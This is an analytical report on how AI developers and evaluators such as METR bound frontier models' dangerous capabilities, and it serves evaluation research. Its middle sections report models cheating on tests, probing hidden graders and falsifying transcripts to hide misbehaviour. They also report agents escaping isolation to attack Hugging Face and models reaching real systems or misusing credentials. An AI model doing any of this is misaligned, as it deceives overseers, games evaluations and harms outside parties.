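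Safeguards also take staff time and computing power that a developer could use elsewhere. Anthropic calls the stricter protections it introduced with Opus 4 precautionary, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. Soon afterwards, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) questioned whether tests like those behind the decision measured the real danger. In the laboratory trial, the AI group had access to Opus 4 among other models and did no better than the internet group on the main outcome. That is too little evidence to call the protections a waste, especially if missing a danger does far more harm than a false alarm.

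A developer that follows this reasoning should expect many false alarms. If it acts whenever the probability of danger reaches 1%, up to 99 of every 100 alarms may be false even if it has judged every case correctly. The public may still conclude that its warnings are worthless. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, recalls that OpenAI delayed releasing its early model GPT-2 because it did not know what effects the model would have. He writes that the delay "sounds funny now" because GPT-2 was harmless, but he thinks the concern was reasonable at the time. He contrasts it with Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos because of a specific ability to find exploitable software flaws. Developers can protect their credibility by stating whether they have demonstrated a danger or only failed to rule it out.

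A warning threshold also stops being useful if every new model exceeds it. In 2025 Anthropic set its threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test at the experts' average of 22.1%, which its previous model had already exceeded. Mythos Preview later scored 57.4% and also passed the company's thresholds on two longer automated virology tasks, yet biologists who used it still made more than twice as many critical errors as the level that would have concerned Anthropic. A developer that relied only on the automated tests could not have seen this difference.

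### One group of users at one date

Someone who favours large margins can reply that these trials do not measure the most a model can do. Hong and colleagues agree, and warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their participants could not study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, and had only four hours of training in using AI. People with more time, more practice and better software might get much more from the same models.

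The researchers also made the work easier than it would be elsewhere by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the tasks and not asking anyone to combine them into one continuous project. The completion rates are therefore not a minimum estimate of what novices could achieve in the real world, with or without AI.

The reply is still correct about capability, because ordinary users try only some of the feasible ways to use a model. Averages also hide the most successful users, who may matter most if one success could cause great harm. In the Mythos Preview trial, protocols contained an average of 4.3 critical errors, and the best contained two.

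An exam score can therefore overestimate what novices achieve with a model and underestimate what a skilled team could achieve. If a developer finds that novices gained little, it has reason to lower its estimate of the risk from novices, but not its upper bound for everyone else. It also shouldn't use the lower estimate for long, because new models soon replace the ones tested. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the laboratory trial was still running, and by the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, developers had replaced most of the models their participants had used.

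Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using equations fitted to earlier trials. Researchers would run new trials mainly as spot checks or when a prediction is worrying. This would be faster, but they would need many comparable trials to fit the equations, and the laboratory result gives reason to doubt that benchmark scores predict practical uplift well. For now, developers need more trials with people. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's conclusions about chemical and biological risk, urges the company to run larger trials and commission independent risk assessments.

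## Pre-release assessments compared with later events

Outside reviewers can criticise the reasoning behind a capability assessment once a developer publishes it. Later events provide another check, because a claim that a model cannot do something is wrong if the model then does it. A period without incidents is much weaker evidence that the claim was right. Claims with a number and a date are the easiest to check, and METR has made several.

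### GPT-5 and a forecast with a date

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon on software tasks at 2 hours 17 minutes. METR concluded that GPT-5 and incremental improvements on it were very unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or to acquire and defend the resources the models would need to operate independently of people. METR treats these two abilities as precursors of an AI takeover.

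METR relied partly on information from OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the company's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR also had AI software review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review suggested that the model was not underperforming on purpose, and it found many cases of cheating.

In November 2025 METR used the same approach for a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and published a summary of OpenAI's assurances. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, had shared every technique known to improve performance drastically, and knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. Such assurances can reduce uncertainty about the elicitation gap because a developer may know techniques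 that outside testers do not, but they cannot cover a capability that the developer has also missed.

METR also checked whether it might have underestimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose time horizon it put at about 2 hours 40 minutes. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, but performance improved little beyond 5 million. Two other scaffolds seemed to do worse than METR's own. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. METR did not consider any of these changes large enough to affect its conclusions.

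METR then set an upper bound on the time horizons of models OpenAI might build over the next six months. It combined plausible values for the current model's horizon (95% interval 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes) with plausible rates of improvement based on OpenAI's earlier models. It also allowed for the fact that OpenAI might have been using an equally capable model internally for about two months. For each future date, METR took the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded, which for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. It believed that most other versions of the calculation would give less than 20 hours, still too low for either danger. The forecast assumed no algorithmic breakthrough or exceptionally large increase in computing power.

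OpenAI's later models stayed below 13 hours 25 minutes on METR's usual scoring. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, twice the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 two months earlier, which implies about six hours for GPT-5.2. In June 2026, after the forecast period ended, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours using its usual scoring.

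Anthropic's Mythos Preview, however, had a horizon of at least 16 hours when METR tested an early version in March 2026. METR's forecast covered only OpenAI, so this result did not refute it. But a regulator who had used the forecast's figure as a ceiling for the whole industry would probably have been wrong within four months.

The comparison is rough because METR changed its test in between. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an increase from 170 to 228 tasks, and from 14 to 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or longer. Lee gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about three hours, while METR's original estimate was 2 hours 17 minutes. Some of the apparent progress between November and March may therefore have come from the new tasks.

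### When a test runs out of hard tasks

METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a logistic curve to an agent's successes and failures. Such a curve can have the form

ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = β × ln(*H* / *t*)

Here *P* is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes a person time *t*, *H* is its 50% horizon, and β describes how quickly *P* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the right-hand side is zero, so *P* is 50%. To estimate *H*, evaluators need short tasks that the agent usually completes and long ones that it usually fails. If it completes nearly all the tasks, many large values of *H* fit the results almost equally well.

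METR was already near this limit in November 2025. A hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. The upper bound of METR's forecast for April was therefore close to the longest horizon it knew its test could measure.

Adding longer tasks helped only for a while. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the new set, and METR's 95% interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein, whom Lee quotes, stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

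The interval for Mythos Preview was 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, and that METR therefore gives no precise estimates above that length. A model with a 50% chance of completing each of five such tasks would complete at least four of them about 19% of the time if it attempted each once, so a good result on these tasks does little to distinguish a true success rate of 50% from a much higher one.

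"At least 16 hours" is an uncertain lower bound, since the interval begins at 8.5 hours. METR believed that its test could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones, but the test could not measure how far above 16 hours Mythos Preview's limit lay.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests that would grade its work. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

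| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Counting a cheat as a failure can make the horizon too short, because the model might have completed the task honestly if it could not cheat. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do, and 270 hours is far beyond the test's reliable range. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the ones evaluators most need when a model is this capable. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

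Counting cheating as success rather than failure changed the horizon by a factor of about 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and at least 24 for Sol. Sol and Mythos Preview were tested on the same tasks, but Sol's behaviour made the scoring rule matter much more than it had seven months earlier.

METR therefore relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Based on these, it believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement.

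This is reasonable as a best estimate, since an enormous leap in capability would probably have shown up on several benchmarks, but it is weaker as an upper bound. The benchmark scores came from the developer, and a model that cheats on one test may cheat on others. An argument from the trend also cannot rule out a break in the trend, which is what evaluators most need to detect when assessing safety. And the state of the art included Mythos Preview, whose limit METR had been unable to measure.

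### The Hugging Face incident

Less than two weeks later, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit a given software flaw. The agents used several models, including Sol and an unreleased one that OpenAI calls a "highly-persistent internal model". OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

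These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that many of the agents had impossible tasks because of mistakes in the benchmark. These agents looked for ways to cheat and soon worked out the expected answers, but they believed the scoring software would also check how they had got them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked.

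The researchers understand that OpenAI had not implemented this check. An agent could have received credit for submitting the answer to an impossible task, which would have made the model look more capable on the benchmark than it was. The agents were also demonstrating abilities that the benchmark did not score.

#### Was it an unmeasured capability?

METR's time horizon describes an agent working alone. In July the agents divided work among themselves, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and ran projects that outlasted individual agents. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the group.

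A model's capabilities include what a thousand communicating copies can do together, since running that many is feasible. METR's test did not measure this. The incident does not show that 11.3 hours was too low for a single copy of Sol, because several models took part and a group can finish a long project even if each member handles only a short piece. Evaluators who report an upper bound from a single-agent test should state that it applies to single agents.

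The incident also weakens an assumption behind METR's November forecast. METR had treated benchmark results as a rough upper bound on real-world ability, because agents usually did worse outside the tests. It cited agents that could solve hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. The evidence for that pattern came largely from agents working alone, so it may not hold for large groups.

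#### Was it unexpected behaviour?

OpenAI and METR had both reported in June that Sol cheated and overstepped its instructions. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a simulation in which OpenAI gave Sol real coding tasks from its employees. In about one task in 400, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. At that rate, 20,000 agents working independently would produce about 50 such cases. Some misbehaviour was therefore to be expected in a test with tens of thousands of agents, especially when many had impossible tasks.

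The scale and the cooperation were much more surprising. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the investigators, lists what she had got wrong beforehand. She had thought that a few agents had broken out separately, that reports of messages between them might be garbled, and that they had attacked Hugging Face to steal answers. She had also not previously seen agents make sophisticated efforts to cover up their misbehaviour.

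In June, METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected Sol's overt misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more worrying tendencies. But in July, agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. The falsifications they saw were small, fairly obvious tests aimed at the scoring software. Cotra points out that more extensive ones might have been harder to detect.

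Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that researchers have fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat in pursuit of a very long-term goal beyond the task at hand. The July agents fit this description, since they were trying to pass a test. But they still attacked an outside company, so the absence of long-term goals does not limit harm much.

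#### Was it failed containment?

Containment failed, since the agents reached one another and then the outside world. A commenter on Cotra's essay asked why OpenAI had not run the test on machines with no connection to the internet or to other machines. That would probably have prevented the attack, but it would not have changed what the agents could do if somebody later gave them a connection.

Underestimating a model's capabilities can also make the test itself dangerous, because engineers build the test environment to contain the capabilities they expect. According to a commentary in SC Media, the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw. If OpenAI had expected its models to find such flaws, it would have had reason to add further barriers.

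The containment failure best explains how the harm reached another company, and the tendencies reported in June help explain why the agents tried. For setting an upper bound on capabilities, the most important new evidence is about what the agents could do as a group.

This account may still change. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading, and their data lacked some of the relevant communication. OpenAI's investigation was still under way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigations to establish whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

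### Real systems mistaken for tests

In July Anthropic disclosed incidents with a different cause. After reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, the company found three cases in which its models had reached real systems from test environments run by outside firms. Two of the organisations it was able to contact had not noticed.

OpenAI reported a similar case involving Irregular. The testers had told a model that it had no internet access, but it did. The name of a fictional target happened to match that of a real website, and the model broke into that site, treating it as part of the exercise. SC Media reports that Irregular traced the incidents its customers disclosed to the same fault in one test scenario.

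These were mainly failures of containment. In the OpenAI case, the model did roughly what the testers had asked, but to the wrong target. The incidents still provide some evidence about capability, because a successful attack on a real system sets a lower bound however realistic the test was. However, three cases in 141,000 runs is not a success rate, because most runs may have had no route to a real target.

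Such faults can also inflate test scores, since an agent might look up solutions without its testers knowing that it had internet access. The SC Media commentary recommends that evaluators record the exact configuration of every run. If they later discover a fault, they can work out which results it affected.

### Forecasts of faster AI research

METR also predicted in November 2025 that models on the existing trend were unlikely to speed up AI research more than tenfold within six months. Later evidence is consistent with this. By October 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI, and said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Progress in capabilities is not quite the same as researchers' speed, and OpenAI may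 differ from Anthropic, but a tenfold increase looks very unlikely.

More precise forecasts did less well. Zvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. METR's central estimate was well above Greenblatt's range, although the bottom of METR's uncertainty range just touches the top of his. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which is consistent with METR's result.

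In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. Part of Anthropic's evidence came from a survey about how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could do all of it.

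By October that possibility had become METR's best estimate of what was happening. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and less by working autonomously. This supports METR's criticism of Anthropic's argument, but Opus 4.6 may nonetheless have posed very little risk, as Anthropic concluded.

METR did not set a new upper bound based on its findings. It saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Zvi extrapolates from the acceleration to AI systems that might fully automate their own improvement in less than a year, though he calls this extrapolation naive. Doubling the rate of progress in one year does not show that it will double again in the next. METR's wide upper limit of tenfold held,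 while Greenblatt's narrow range was probably too low after only part of a year.

### Which result would show danger?

Events could contradict METR's forecasts because METR had stated numbers. According to *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, developers' reports from 2025 usually did not say which test result would have indicated danger:

- Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" enable progress through the key stages of making a weapon. It published results from six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human performance.
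- OpenAI stated that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and the company did not say what share would have been sufficient.
- Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on all three of its simulated networks but gave no score. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three.

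A threshold is also of little use if a developer can change its meaning after the test. The same commentary notes that when Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7, it said one biology test was too easy to be used to rule out danger. Anthropic later reported that the Claude 4 models scored below that test's threshold, without mentioning its earlier judgment.

One reader of the commentary defended high thresholds, arguing that current tests do not require a model to remember things over long periods or to keep learning, and that this may explain much of the difference between a good score and practical usefulness. The laboratory trial with novices gives this view some support. But the argument does not justify leaving a threshold unpublished, since a company can publish a high threshold as easily as a low one.

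Some companies avoid the problem by comparing a new model with an old one. Anthropic based part of its July 2026 case for Claude Opus 5 on its judgement that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. METR similarly described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a small step beyond GPT-5. Like OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3, these arguments depend on the assessment of the older model. In a long series of comparisons, an error about the first model carries over to all the others.

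### How much testers get to see

Outside evaluators may get only a few days with a model. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for SecureBio to evaluate GPT-6 Astra, but SecureBio received four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing organisation, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

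More time would not solve every problem. Testers often share a single connection to the model with a usage cap, so they may be unable to run the long attempts that improved performance so much in retests. New tests can also be very expensive. In Axios, Chris Canal of the evaluation company EquiStamp describes a request for a test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. His company would have to buy each flaw for $50,000 to $100,000, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments.

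Even government testers may not see the final version of a model. The UK's AISI tested GPT-5.5 before its release and found a serious weakness in its safeguards. OpenAI said it then fixed the weakness, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly verify the final version. Outsiders then have to rely on the developer's own tests for any dangerous abilities it plans to control through safeguards.

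Because companies give testers access voluntarily, testers have to maintain good relations with them, former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. METR has disclosed that its free use of companies' products and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve METR's report on Sol. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

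As Barnett and Thiergart warned, a test just before release may also come too late. The agents in July did their harm during an internal test. METR has begun to assess whole companies at regular intervals instead of individual models at release. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

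According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), this access allowed METR to bound the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. The attack on Hugging Face followed within weeks. It suggests that an assessment of a company can go out of date as quickly as an assessment of a model, although it did not refute the finding, which was about February and March.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* listed no evaluation of an individual model after its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, 2026. METR's later study of Anthropic drew on internal benchmark scores, computing data and about 15 staff interviews. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outside readers can see METR's conclusion about the acceleration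 but cannot check much of the evidence behind it.

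## How evaluation teams can handle what they cannot measure

When a model fails a test, evaluators rarely have time to try every prompt, tool and training method that might have helped. In 2024 METR published guidelines for estimating what a moderate amount of further effort would achieve, without doing all of that work first. Evaluators read the failed runs, decide which failures would be easy to fix, and adjust the score.

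### METR's procedure, step by step

The team needs two sets of tasks, a development set to practise on and a test set for the final measurement. It gives the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, along with the best scaffold it has, and studies what goes wrong on the development set. METR sorts the failures into three kinds:

- *Spurious failures* say little about the model's ability, and a small fix would remove them on almost any task. Examples are a refusal, a crash, or a scaffold that cuts off part of the instructions.
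- *Real failures* have no obvious fix. The model may misunderstand a technical concept or forget its goal.
- *Trade-offs* have an easy fix for one task that might make the model worse at others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes elsewhere.

The team removes all the spurious failures it finds on the development set and works on the other major causes of failure, or at least the five most important. It then runs the test set. If a spurious failure appears, the team can fix the problem and rerun the task, repair the run by hand and continue, or count it as a success. Real failures still count as failures. The team can treat trade-offs as spurious, or try to fix them on the development set and accept any that remain in the test.

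Suppose a model attempts 20 test tasks and fails ten:

| Run | What went wrong | Kind of failure | Result after handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The scaffold cut off the end of the instructions | Spurious | Success on rerun |
| 2 | The model refused on ethical grounds | Spurious | Success by assumption |
| 3 | The model submitted unchecked work with most of its budget left | Spurious | Success after a reminder |
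| 4 | The marking software rejected a correct answer | Spurious | Success |
| 5 | The run crashed | Spurious | Failure on rerun, through faulty reasoning |
| 6 | The model checked every step and ran out of tokens | Trade-off | Team's choice |
| 7 | The browser could not display an unusual page | Trade-off | Team's choice |
| 8 | The model misunderstood a technical concept | Real | Failure |
| 9 | The model forgot something it had found earlier | Real | Failure |
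| 10 | The model's history was too long to compress without losing vital details | Real | Failure |

The original score was 50%. Correcting the spurious failures raises it to 70%, and treating the trade-offs as successes raises it to 80%. A team that wants an upper bound should start from 80%. Counting run 5 as a success instead of repeating it would have raised the score to 85%. Counting a run as a success takes less work than repeating it but can overstate the model's capabilities.

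The team has to explain every remaining failure, so an outside reviewer can check this work by reading the transcripts. METR also lists warning signs. If the score drops sharply after a team excludes or repeats some runs, the team may be gaming the test. Poor results on easy tasks suggest weak elicitation. If a model scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on repeated attempts at a ten-point task, the instructions may be ambiguous, or a lucky guess may be enough to score well.

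Next, the team runs the whole procedure on a reference model whose abilities are well known. If that model scores much lower than expected, something is wrong with the procedure. METR suggests trying the procedure on a password-locked model too.

The team then writes a report and declares that it knows of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that any safety margin it used is large enough. Ideally, another team tries to beat the result, and somebody later compares the projected performance with what the model achieved. These comparisons give evaluators the record of past errors they need to set a probabilistic bound.

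METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only." It had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the three kinds of failure behave as expected. Even so, its minimum requirements, which include letting the model reason at length and use a command line, would have prevented the underestimate in CyberSecEval 2.

The weakest part of the procedure is the category of real failures, because a failure counts as real if nobody sees an obvious fix. METR acknowledges that some of these failures come from scaffolds that would take a lot of work to improve. In the example, a better memory system might turn runs 9 and 10 into successes. A sandbagging model could also make a plausible mistake like the one in run 8, and the team would count it as a real failure. Evaluators therefore still need to fine-tune the model on good answers to the same tasks.

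### What has changed since 2024

Developers now help evaluators elicit a model's capabilities. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR received the final model and a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw reasoning, instructions for setting up OpenAI's scaffold, and updated answers to a questionnaire.

Evaluators also have to examine successes more closely. In 2024 METR was concerned mainly about memorised solutions and wanted specific evidence before a team excluded a high-scoring task. By 2026 models cheated so often that the result could depend on how evaluators scored those runs. If two of the ten original successes in the example came from cheating, marking those runs as failures would give a final score of 70%, and marking them as successes would give 80%. METR believes prompts and the exact wording of a task influence how often a model cheats, so a team could clarify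 the instructions and run those two tasks again.

The tasks have become longer and less clear-cut. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence on public models in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

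METR's sorting procedure is harder to apply to such work. In 2024 METR expected that an attentive non-specialist could recognise spurious failures caused by a model's habits. That is realistic when a model forgets to check its answer, but when it chooses a poor research direction, even an expert may need weeks to notice. The expert may then disagree with colleagues about whether better instructions would have helped.

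### Gaining an advantage over later users

Evaluators can test a model without its safeguards to elicit capabilities that later users might not. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this as standard in cybersecurity evaluations. The result then does not depend on whether anyone later finds a way around the safeguards.

Evaluators with access to the weights can also fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, which most customers of a closed model cannot do. They can spend more than a likely attacker could, for example $10,000 per task if they are worried about individuals who could spend $1,000. Expert staff can write better demonstrations, recognise near misses and repair the scaffold. A foreign government may match the experts and the budget, so those two advantages matter mostly against individuals and small groups.

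Scaffolds are harder for outsiders to judge because companies often keep their best ones secret. *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, an essay on evaluation practice, recommends that a developer show that its scaffold is at least as good as a known baseline. The developer can report the model's score with a public scaffold and how much better the model scores with the developer's own.

A skilled evaluation team may still miss improvements that a large number of users would find. Suppose each member of a 20-person team has a 1% chance of finding a major improvement, while each outside user has a 0.1% chance. If everyone works independently, the team has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of finding one, while at least one of 10,000 outside users almost certainly will. Evaluators of a widely used model therefore depend on access that only they have and on testing again when users discover something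 new.

### Setting a margin and an expiry date

A safety margin should cover a specific period and specific kinds of improvement. Suppose a model completes 30% of the tasks in a computer-intrusion test, and its results at several token budgets suggest it would reach 38% at the largest budget the relevant attackers could afford. When the company retested earlier models, new tools had raised their scores by up to 4 points a month. A margin of 12 points would cover three months of such gains and give an upper bound of 50%. If the company's danger threshold is 55%, it can treat the model as below the threshold for those three months.

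The team then tests the same weights with the latest tools, and the projected score for the largest budget is now 44%. Adding the same margin gives an upper bound of 56%, which is above the threshold. The company should now treat the model as capable, although nobody has retrained it and no test has shown it scoring above 55%.

Besides testing on a fixed schedule, a team should retest as soon as a new tool produces a large gain on a comparable model, because a new scaffold can raise a score by far more than 12 points at once.

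### Precursor tests

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes bottleneck assessments, which are similar to testing for precursors. Experts identify a skill whose absence prevents serious harm, such as laboratory technique among novices, and evaluators test whether the model would supply it. If the bottleneck would remain even after the model was widely released, the developer can argue that the risk is low.

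The Forum presents this as an intermediate step. A developer first compares a new model with an older one that it considers safe. If the new model is more capable, the developer looks for remaining bottlenecks. If it finds none, it simulates a large part of the threat, for example by having novices carry out a harmless version of the main steps with and without the model. The simulation is slower and more expensive, but the developer no longer has to assume that one particular skill is the obstacle.

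A precursor is useful only if it gives enough warning. If tests are *i* months apart and stronger safeguards take *s* months to prepare, the precursor has to appear more than *i* + *s* months before the danger. Suppose it appears three months ahead, tests are two months apart and the safeguards take six weeks. In the worst case, the developer notices the precursor with one month left and finishes the safeguards two weeks late. Testing every month would leave two weeks to spare.

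Even frequent tests may not give early warning of a capability because, as Barnett and Thiergart object, its precursors may not appear first. Human experts usually learn basic techniques before advanced ones, but models do not always develop skills in that order. For example, agents that could program well still mismanaged a vending machine. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. The Frontier Model Forum advises separate assessments when a model gains a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, even if the model looks less capable on traditional tests.

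The objection is weaker when the precursor is part of the dangerous task. An agent that can never complete the first five steps of a ten-step intrusion cannot finish it by that route. General programming skill, by contrast, may accompany the ability to break into networks without being necessary for every attack. Even when a precursor is necessary for one route, failing at it does not rule out others, such as obtaining a password from an employee.

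Precursors are most useful for deciding when to start more expensive tests. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* accepts easier tests or weaker elicitation as long as the developer is doing the full evaluation properly by the time a model crosses a danger threshold. Developers can follow this rule only if they leave room for error in their forecasts.

### Four precautionary classifications

If evaluators can neither demonstrate a danger nor rule it out, a developer can apply the safeguards it would use for a dangerous model. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, after its trial of written plans. It added measures to prevent the model from helping with weapons and strengthened its protection against theft of the weights. Later evidence has not settled whether Opus 4 was dangerous, because the laboratory trial with novices was too small.

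In July 2025, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks. The company wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It nevertheless treated the agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, and added monitoring and enforcement against abusive accounts. The laboratory trial, which included OpenAI models from the same period, also did not settle this question.

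In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in that area, again as a precaution, and the company reserved some advanced uses for trusted customers. OpenAI's models became considerably better at cyberattacks over the following months. That makes the timing look sensible, but a later model's abilities do not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed the threshold.

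The evidence about GPT-6 Astra became much stronger within a few weeks. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached "Critical", the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On September 1, OpenAI classified the model as Critical in *Path to Astra* and limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

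Evidence published later supports the decision about Astra. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a simulated attack through a software supplier against targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The result therefore reflects the model's tendencies as well as its ability. It sets a lower bound on what Astra can do in a simulation, but real defenders might have stopped some of the attacks.

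Safeguards make a precautionary decision hard to check afterwards. If nobody misuses the model, it may have been harmless or the safeguards may have worked. A developer can distinguish these possibilities only by continuing to test a version without safeguards. The developer should therefore announce a precautionary classification together with the experiment that would settle the question and the date it expects the result.

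### Looking for capabilities nobody thought to test

#### Open-ended exploration

Testers can give a model varied tools and loosely defined goals and see what it manages to do. OpenAI automates part of this kind of testing to find misbehaviour. *How we measure alignment* describes the company's auditor agents, which change a model's task and surroundings, observe its response and adapt their next attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. OpenAI turns confirmed findings into fixed tests for later models. Evaluators could use the same method to look for unexpected successes.

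Good–Turing estimation can help a team decide when to stop searching. If 12 of 40 surprising successes are each the only example of their kind, the next one has roughly a 30% chance of being of a new kind. But automated explorers may overlook whole areas. The models in METR's November tests could not design a useful evaluation, so people still have to suggest many of the areas to search, at least until someone gets better results from the models.

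#### Varied teams

Teams with different backgrounds are less likely to share a blind spot. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's hope that they would "uncover failures we may not have anticipated." Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has given a METR team what it calls employee-like access and also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

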